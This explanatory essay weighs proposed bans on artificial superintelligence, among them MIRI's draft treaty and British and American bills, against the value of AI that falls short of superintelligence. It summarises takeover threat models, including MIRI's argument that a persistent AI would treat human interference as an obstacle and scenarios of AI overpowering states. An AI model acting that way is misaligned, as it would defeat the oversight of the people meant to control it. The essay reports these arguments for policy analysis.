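# Would a ban on superintelligence also restrict useful AI?

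## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and what is a precursor?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Since late 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed banning its development by national law or international treaty, mostly because they believe nobody could control it. AI companies hope to build it by improving the general-purpose models that people already pay for, so most of the drafted bans also restrict some AI that falls short of superintelligence. The drafts differ in which of these less capable systems they restrict, so the effect on useful AI would depend on the draft.

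### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. A single system would qualify if it could do the work of a competent accountant, physicist or translator, and every other kind of mental work. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far outperform the best people at all mental work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now.

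Companies train these models with a program that adjusts billions of numerical parameters to improve the model's outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives some examples. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the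 same draft.

Post-training is further training after a model's first large training run. DeepSeek post-trained V3 to make R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Inference means running a trained model without training it further, as when a student asks a chatbot to explain a proof. The distinction between training and inference keeps coming up in the drafts because a government could forbid training new models and still let people run the old ones.

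### The October 2025 statement and the calls for a treaty

The best-known demand for a ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, launched it in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It has gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

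The sentence doesn't specify who would declare a consensus or what share of the public would amount to buy-in. People with quite different hopes have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects their comments. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, writes about what it would take to advance toward superintelligence safely. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it at all. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, writes that this "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

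The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based that on the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, but someone can reject unregulated development without opposing a race. The 64% figure is a better guide to support for the statement.

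The organisers want controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, and they deny that they want to slow AI down. Read literally, the one-sentence statement places no limit on anything short of superintelligence, so a company could train every model leading up to it.

Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, signed the statement. In a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, titled *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he asks Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states that would prohibit it everywhere. He compares the situation to the first nuclear test. Some of the physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne writes that AI scientists have no such reassuring result.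 He adds that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that no one can control. That holds for a government that shares his view of the risk, but one that expects to control its own superintelligence would see its interest differently, and his coalition would have to persuade that government too.

Unlike Browne, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes limits on lesser systems too. In remarks to The Epoch Times, published in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, he asks countries to start work on an international agreement that would halt superintelligence everywhere and "monitor and restrict precursor technologies". ControlAI's strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, follows the same order as Browne's, with individual countries legislating first and a treaty following once enough of them have done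 so.

### What the bills count as superintelligence

Legislators introduced two such bills in September 2026. The British one is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought to Parliament. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines an ASI system as an AI that can cause serious damage to national security because it can subvert or neutralise the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An AI that was better at medicine than every doctor in the country but had no such power would fall outside the definition.

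The American bill defines superintelligence more broadly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define ASI in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" means the definition includes AGI, and because a broad range is less than all domains, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill differently, saying the AI must surpass human abilities across most fields. That wording would not ban AI that only matches human abilities.

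Neither bill is close to becoming law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private members' bills such as Sobel's very rarely pass, and both chambers of Congress have sent the American proposal to committee.

### Why the drafts reach past superintelligence itself

To enforce a treaty that banned only finished superintelligence, an inspector would have to know before a training run began that it would produce superintelligence. Nobody can tell this in advance, because developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training. The MIRI drafters write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they limit compute instead because no one can confidently predict those capabilities beforehand. Testing after training doesn't help much either under their legal definition of ASI, which is an AI that could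 plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. By the time a test detected such a system, the violation would already be, or come close to being, the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

The draft treaty would forbid steps toward artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its text also appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under *Article I*, states would give up activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The stated reason is uncertainty about when further progress would produce ASI. Any unauthorised development above the treaty's limits would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not need to prove the developer's intent.

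MIRI also wants to stop early because it thinks human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. *The Problem* argues that an AI can gain speed from extra hardware and help redesign itself. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days was far stronger than any human player. But Go makes fast progress easier because it has exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as the computer can play. Most scientific or commercial work offers nothing similar, so general AI might stay around human level for longer than a Go program did. That would not defeat the case for restricting earlier steps, which depends only on the claim that nobody can identify the fatal training run in advance.

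Almost any improvement in general AI is a small advance toward superintelligence, so the phrase "materially advance" doesn't forbid anything definite until somebody lists the activities it covers. Campaigners and legislators usually call the things on such a list precursors, and they use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "precursor"

A precursor can be an earlier model in a series of increasingly large models that leads to superintelligence. Much of the progress in AI has come from training larger models with more compute, and if superintelligence arrives the same way, today's frontier models are precursors. This meaning covers most of what people now buy as general-purpose AI, including chat assistants, programming tools, and software that reads contracts or summarises research. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and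 between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. A ban on precursors in this sense could leave all of them in use, because a treaty can stop the next training run without shutting down existing models. Users would lose whatever improvements the next model would have brought.

MIRI doubts that one could keep the successor and remove only its dangerous part. Customers want AI that can finish long tasks and get around obstacles, and MIRI's *The Problem* argues that the same persistence would lead a superintelligence to treat human interference as another obstacle. If so, the feature that makes each new model worth paying for also makes the line of models dangerous. Today's chatbots are weak evidence either way, since the argument concerns systems much more capable than their users.

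ControlAI's campaign plan uses "precursor" differently, for AI that can automate dangerous work. The precursors it would have governments prohibit include "automated AI research and hacking". Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, is a worry because it could create a feedback loop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the conference version of the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want AI progress to halt before anyone creates an AGI that can automate AI research. Such a system could find more efficient algorithms, which could make up for any restriction on hardware.

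An automated researcher would also change what regulators have to watch. An ordinary frontier model contributes to superintelligence mainly when people use what they have learned to build the next model, but an automated researcher contributes whenever someone runs it. Controls would therefore have to cover inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues regard this as much more invasive and give it as a reason for stopping sooner.

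The useful products that a ban could affect are coding agents, AI assistants that design and run experiments, and security tools that find holes in software before criminals do. AI research consists largely of writing code, running it and working out why it failed. A system that can repair a bank's payment software by itself would probably be of some use in repairing a training program too. ControlAI would require companies to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

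"Precursor" can also refer to an algorithm or a chip that makes the final step cheaper, rather than to an AI system. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two years and below 10²² in a little over six, without anybody training a larger model. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of the average trend.

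Restricting this kind of precursor would affect people who have no interest in superintelligence. A better algorithm that lets a small group build a dangerous model also lets a university train a model for a neglected language on the few chips it owns. More efficient chips lower electricity bills for AI services. The MIRI draft would restrict research on both such algorithms and such chips, but would expressly permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

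The British bill uses its own term, "ASI precursor resource", and part of the definition is that the resource must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput. Chips meet that requirement, but a new training algorithm or a model that automates research does not. ControlAI therefore uses "precursor" differently in its campaign plan and in the bill it drafted, so a software company that hears a law "restricts precursors" still knows very little about whether its coding agent is affected.

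### Four positions

MIRI would halt AI development well below the frontier, with no new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took.

A halt at the frontier would leave released models in use and stop work on anything beyond them. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to this. It would freeze the training and modification of systems that took 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place.

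Other proposals would let development continue slowly under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which stricter rules would apply. The treaty would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development above the threshold if the risks were unacceptable.

The last position, which the British and US governments both currently hold, is to have no ban. The British government will not support Sobel's bill, and it still refused after more than 70 MPs and peers asked for its backing (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The Trump administration is further from a ban, because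 its executive order rules out even mandatory licensing before a company releases a new model.

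## How much are AI systems short of superintelligence worth?

How much people would lose under each of these positions depends on how much good the restricted AI would have done. People already get some of that good from the models on sale. They will benefit more from the same models as they learn to use AI well (the learning gain). Models more capable than today's but still short of superintelligence would add further benefits (the capability gain).

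If governments stopped all new training tomorrow, a hospital whose doctors use a chatbot to write up their notes would keep the chatbot. The hospital could go on reorganising its clinics around it and save more time each year, but it would never get a later model that noticed a rare disease the doctors had missed. A halt to training would therefore mainly prevent gains from more capable models. It would also slightly reduce the other benefits, because existing models would slowly go out of date without newer training data. A treaty like MIRI's, which would also restrict research on efficient algorithms and chips, would slow the fall in the cost of running AI.

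### What businesses get from today's models

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the answers. Earlier figures are lower and not comparable because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It now asks about AI used in any business function.

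The bureau changed its wording again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the change to an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence", so the bureau now asks firms about uses such as "virtual SI agents for customer service". A bill to ban superintelligence would need its own definition of the term, at least to avoid banning these customer service agents.

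Other surveys find far more use. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that over 60% of service firms in its region use AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Much of the gap arises because the Census figure gives a five-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but that these firms employed 32% of the workforce.

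Even where firms have adopted AI, most people use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of them used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. Americans spend 5.2% of their working hours using AI, according to St. Louis Fed economists cited by TechInformed.

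The effect on profits is small so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, run in May and June. Only 37% credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the whole business rose from 38% to 44%. 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity. But in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

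People may overrate how much AI helps them, or the time they save may be lost at later steps, before it improves the company's financial results. Software development is the best place to look for this loss, because programmers leave a dated record of each step.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because some present-day non-users may use AI in private. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more batches of code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. In the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, new apps had become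 more common, but people didn't use new apps any more in total than before.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that humans still do after the AI has written the code, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their formula, with equal weights chosen for illustration, shows how strong the effect is. If X is the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it afterwards, output is

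Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the reviewers and their available hours stay the same.

The study couldn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. This saves money but doesn't produce a publicly downloadable app.

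Economists disagree about whether any of this shows in national statistics. Alex Imas used to say in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that it didn't, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the American data.

### Why revenue doesn't measure the benefit

Revenue can understate the benefit of AI. A student who learns calculus from a free chatbot benefits without adding to anyone's revenue. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it consumer surplus, and for a free product this is the whole value. Revenue can also overstate the benefit. If two shoe companies each pay for AI to write advertisements that win customers from the other, the AI company earns money from both, but the shoes are no better.

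Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure the surplus directly. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They plotted the share who refused each amount as a demand curve and took the area under it as the average valuation, which was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. For 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026.

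Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025, less than a tenth of the consumer surplus in the United States alone. The gap was similar in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes two of the same researchers, who compared a surplus of $97 billion that year with about $7 billion of American revenue.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of keen users. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% turned down $500. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, so the total may be too low. It may also be too high, because survey respondents don't always do what they say they would. Respondents were also imagining a month without AI while their classmates and colleagues kept it. Part of what they would lose is an advantage over other people, which nobody would have if everyone lost AI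 at once.

The larger problem for judging a ban is that the researchers asked about losing every AI tool, while a halt to training would leave the released ones running. So $183 billion isn't the yearly cost of a halt. The growth between surveys is a better guide. The surplus rose by $56 billion from July 2025 to March 2026. By the Stanford lab's method, about $31 billion of this came from users valuing AI more, $19 billion from there being more users, and the rest from the two combined. The $31 billion combines the learning gain with the capability gain, because people got more practice and the models got better over those eight months.

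Between March and July 2026, the average value users placed on AI fell slightly, and the total consumer surplus grew only because more people were using it. New users may have valued AI less than early users did, or the older models may already have been able to answer most of what a typical person asks. In the second case, further improvements are worth little to consumers. Four months of survey data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

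### How much more people could learn to do

The most detailed evidence on learning comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (code changes that colleagues have accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

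Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising over months of use. The company reached its target in the tenth month. With stricter controls for anything that affected everyone in a given month, the gain was about 50%. The added changes were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that later had to be undone stayed flat, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered.

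This looks like a large learning gain. But three new frontier models came out during the study, and the company's records don't show which model each developer was using. He and colleagues couldn't separate the models' effects, so some of the apparent gain from practice may be due to better AI. They also regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use. There was hardly any gain on the company's older code, some of which dates from 2012.

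Most organisations have much further to go than this company. Of the American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Liberty Street Economics reports that about a third of the firms that don't use AI told the New York Fed they lack staff with the skills to use it, and that cost was the reason they gave least often. A halt to AI training would not stop these firms from hiring or retraining people. Cost matters more to firms that already use AI heavily. About 20% of the people in McKinsey's survey said cost limited their use, so a treaty that slowed research into cheaper AI would affect them.

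Learning of this kind can take a long time. He and colleagues point to research finding that computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganised their work and taught people new skills. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8% over the next three years. Across an American economy of around $30 trillion, that would be about $240 billion a year. The figure is only a rough guide, because the forecast includes any gains the executives expect from better models, and they can be wrong about their own firms.

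### What better models have added

If a halt had begun in mid-2022, programmers would have had autocomplete and little else. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised the number of finished releases by 10%, while all the tools up to 2026 raised it by 30%. AI has also become more valuable to consumers. In a small survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median user valued it at about 50 cents a month, compared with $11 in March 2026. Some of that growth came from practice, but it seems unlikely that fifteen months of practice with the 2024 models would have produced all of it.

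Scores on difficult tests have risen much faster than output. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test from the research institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the best score had risen from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had corrected faulty problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone can't plausibly explain so large a rise. The test can now measure almost no further progress, because the best score is already close to 100%.

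In October 2026 OpenAI tried to show that such ability is useful outside a test. It published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which people can already buy. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about what kinds of approximate answers computers can find quickly.

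Nobody yet knows how many of these results are right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper on which two others depended, and says the company revised 14 more. A company representative said OpenAI released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

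OpenAI wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Passing that check is strong evidence that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem mathematicians were asking about. Mathematicians also complain that some of the proofs don't explain enough for others to build on them. Like the reviewers at the software company, they can't read as fast as the AI writes.

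The benefit of AI is even less clear in an example from biology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the AI sped up work that people had mostly done, and the benefit is the time it saved them, whether months or years. Neither side has published a figure for the time saved.

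So the mathematics is better evidence than the enzyme is that a model short of superintelligence can do original research. But it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is, since a theorem may go unused for decades. These results will look like early signs to someone who already expects better AI to transform medicine, but they wouldn't convince anyone who doubts it.

### The case for carrying on

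The people who expect the most from AI are counting on future systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out their case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks AI could achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that people alone would have made in fifty to a hundred. He argues that much of modern biology depends on a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that a few very able researchers make most of them. AI could supply millions of such researchers, and he expects they would prevent or cure most cancers and nearly all infectious diseases.

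If he is right, a halt would lead to a great many deaths. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If better AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, each year that a ban delayed the treatments would mean about five million more deaths from cancer alone. On this view, the $183 billion that Americans get from chatbots is a trivial part of what is at stake.

If more code without more reviewers brings limited gains, more ideas for drugs without more laboratories and patients should too. Cells grow at their own speed, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. Amodei allows for these delays but still expects a tenfold acceleration. He argues that trials take so long largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. Statistics partly support this, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice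 as large. But a larger benefit doesn't make it quicker to detect rare side effects or harm that appears after ten years. The tenfold figure is a guess by someone who knows both fields and runs an AI company.

Economists also disagree about how large the gains from AI will be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who finds it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu was writing in 2024 about the tasks that AI models could perform at the time. His argument is a reason to doubt that today's tools will bring large gains, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a model that can do a scientist's whole job would.

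William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can stand in for human researchers, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. It takes over twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, but anyone with enough chips can copy a trained model in minutes. They expect the acceleration even if AI never redesigns itself, and even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than now. If they are right, the world could stop AI development soon after AI can stand in for researchers and still get most of the benefit, but stopping shortly before then would lose nearly all of it.

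Neither this paper nor Amodei's essay on its own implies that AI companies should go faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a century of progress in a decade would also bring new weapons of mass destruction and new tools for dictators, with little time to react. They also mostly set aside the risk that AI escapes human control. Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and cooperation between governments. He would delay the cures somewhat so that they can be reached more safely. Under a permanent ban, the cures would either never be found or have to come from human researchers and whatever specialised AI the ban allowed.

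### Do the largest benefits need superintelligence?

Amodei describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, with a company able to run millions of copies at once. A single copy would be around AGI or slightly beyond, so it needn't be superintelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires even less, only AI that can do what human researchers do. Neither argument depends on a single mind that surpasses all of humanity.

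That helps opponents of a ban less than it seems to. Millions of fast copies working together might amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy did. Even one copy would meet the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill. A million copies that each matched a Nobel laureate, could write software and never tired might well be able to overpower the state, in which case the British bill would ban them too.

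The benefits of models more capable than today's but short of superintelligence are harder to estimate. In software, better tools have added modestly to what people finally ship, because humans still do the last steps. If other work is similar, each new model will add a little until one can do the whole job, and then the gain will be very large. A ban that stopped just short of that model would give up fairly small improvements each year and the large one at the end. Mathematics may be an exception. A proof needs no laboratory and a computer can do much of the checking, so a model well short of superintelligence may already be doing the whole job.

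A model that could do a biologist's whole job could very likely do an AI researcher's too. AI research is in some ways easier, because its experiments run on computers and need no patients. A model good enough to take decades off the search for a cancer drug could probably speed up the design of its own successor first.

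## What would the drafted agreement stop, and what would it allow?

MIRI's draft treaty would halt AI development before anyone trains a model that can do an AI researcher's whole job, and would let people keep the models they already have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, would limit training compute, where owners may keep large groups of chips, and what researchers may work on. The treaty would affect developers immediately but change little at first for someone who uses a chatbot at work. Some developers with no interest in superintelligence would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors.

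### The rules

Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training, defined to include any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Runs within these limits but above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Anyone could carry out a smaller run without telling the authorities.

These limits would affect many more developers than the few that train frontier models, because plenty of small companies can afford runs this large. The drafters calculate that one H100 chip running efficiently would take about 11,700 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, the smallest forbidden run would cost about $560,000. Reaching the post-training limit would cost about $56,000, and a developer would need approval for anything above about $5,600.

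To get a training run approved, a developer would give the treaty's technical body all the training code and supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The developer could only use techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors couldn't take data away, but they could remember what they read, and the drafters list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's risks.

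Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have 120 days to place them in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. The monitors would mainly check whether the chips are training a model or only running one. One way to do this is to limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does.

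The treaty would also restrict research into methods that would significantly improve general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train them. Such methods would weaken a compute limit. In addition, according to *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, the measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. The drafters would restrict some research partly to avoid having to inspect people's home computers later.

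### A hospital that runs a model and a firm that adapts one

A hospital could keep using a chatbot that runs on an AI company's servers. The hospital could also write better prompts or let the chatbot look things up in the latest treatment guidelines. Neither counts as training, because the model's parameters stay the same.

A hospital might have more trouble if it runs the model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building. Two servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but a third in the same building would bring the hospital under the monitoring rules. It might then have to move its chips elsewhere, and the records would have to leave the building too. The draft allows gentler monitoring for sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, and a hospital could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

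Article VII poses a more serious risk to both hospitals. The owner of a group of chips must switch them off if inspectors can't be confident that they aren't being used for anything forbidden. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, acknowledges that which services could continue would depend on how well inspectors could check them. The drafters think that chips that can reliably report their own use are probably two to five years away. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Aaron Scher (2025) calls the whole field of checking chip use "early stage research". Until the field matures, existing services could continue only where there are enough inspectors to watch the chips in person.

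The treaty's governing council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The drafters want the cap to allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". But much of the benefit still to come from existing models depends on more people using them more heavily, which takes chips. If demand grew much faster than the cap allowed, the price of running a model would rise, and hospitals would compete for chips with every other user. Hospitals in countries outside the treaty would be worse off, since members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

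Now take an insurance firm that wants to adapt an existing model to its own policies and claims. The compute for ordinary training is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the firm has 100 million tokens of documents, the training takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is less than 1% of the amount that needs approval, so the firm could go ahead without asking anyone.

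The company that made the model could do much more before it reached the post-training limit:

D = 10²³ / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹

That is about 170 billion tokens, or more than twenty times the text of the English Wikipedia. It would be enough to teach the model several years of news, court decisions and medical research, or to make it much better at a language that was rare in its training data. DeepSeek-V3's training took thirty times as much compute, so this would be too little to rebuild the model.

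The limit would be tighter for training that teaches a model to reason, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and the program strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Writing the attempts takes about two more operations per parameter for each token, so the same 10²³ FLOP would cover about 125 billion tokens, or 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The drafters estimate that DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that R1, the reasoning model made from it, took about 4 × 10²⁴ in total. Both numbers are rounded, so the difference is imprecise, but the extra training was probably several times the limit. A company could therefore keep an old model's knowledge up to date, but would find it hard to make the kind of improvement that turned V3 into R1.

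Article IV as drafted has a gap, because it limits each run separately and doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. A company could try to reach 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training through a hundred runs, each just small enough to need no approval. This would take about two years on an unmonitored group of 16 chips, which makes it unattractive, but a final treaty would do better to count the total across runs.

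### A university laboratory

According to MIRI, sixteen H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so most academic groups could keep their machines. Without permission, a group could train a model with 7 billion parameters on some 240 billion tokens, which would take 10²² FLOP, or about a week on those chips. That is enough for a good deal of research on how language models learn. The chip limit might be lowered, though. Scher described a limit of eight chips in his talk, and the drafters write that they might have to go back to it. The head of the technical body could also change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk, and this could disrupt experiments already under way.

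The treaty would regulate research more by its subject than by the number of chips a laboratory has. It would permit and encourage AI research for specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. Research into much more efficient ways to train general-purpose models would be restricted, even if it used a single chip. The technical body would class such research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

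It is hard to predict which methods will have only a specific use. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. An official might have approved their proposal as a translation project, but the transformer became the basis of nearly every general-purpose language model since. The drafters partly anticipate this problem and would have each country set up a secure system where scientists report restricted discoveries they make by accident. But a scientist who reports one might lose the right to publish the best result of her career, so she would have a strong incentive to describe it as having only a specific use.

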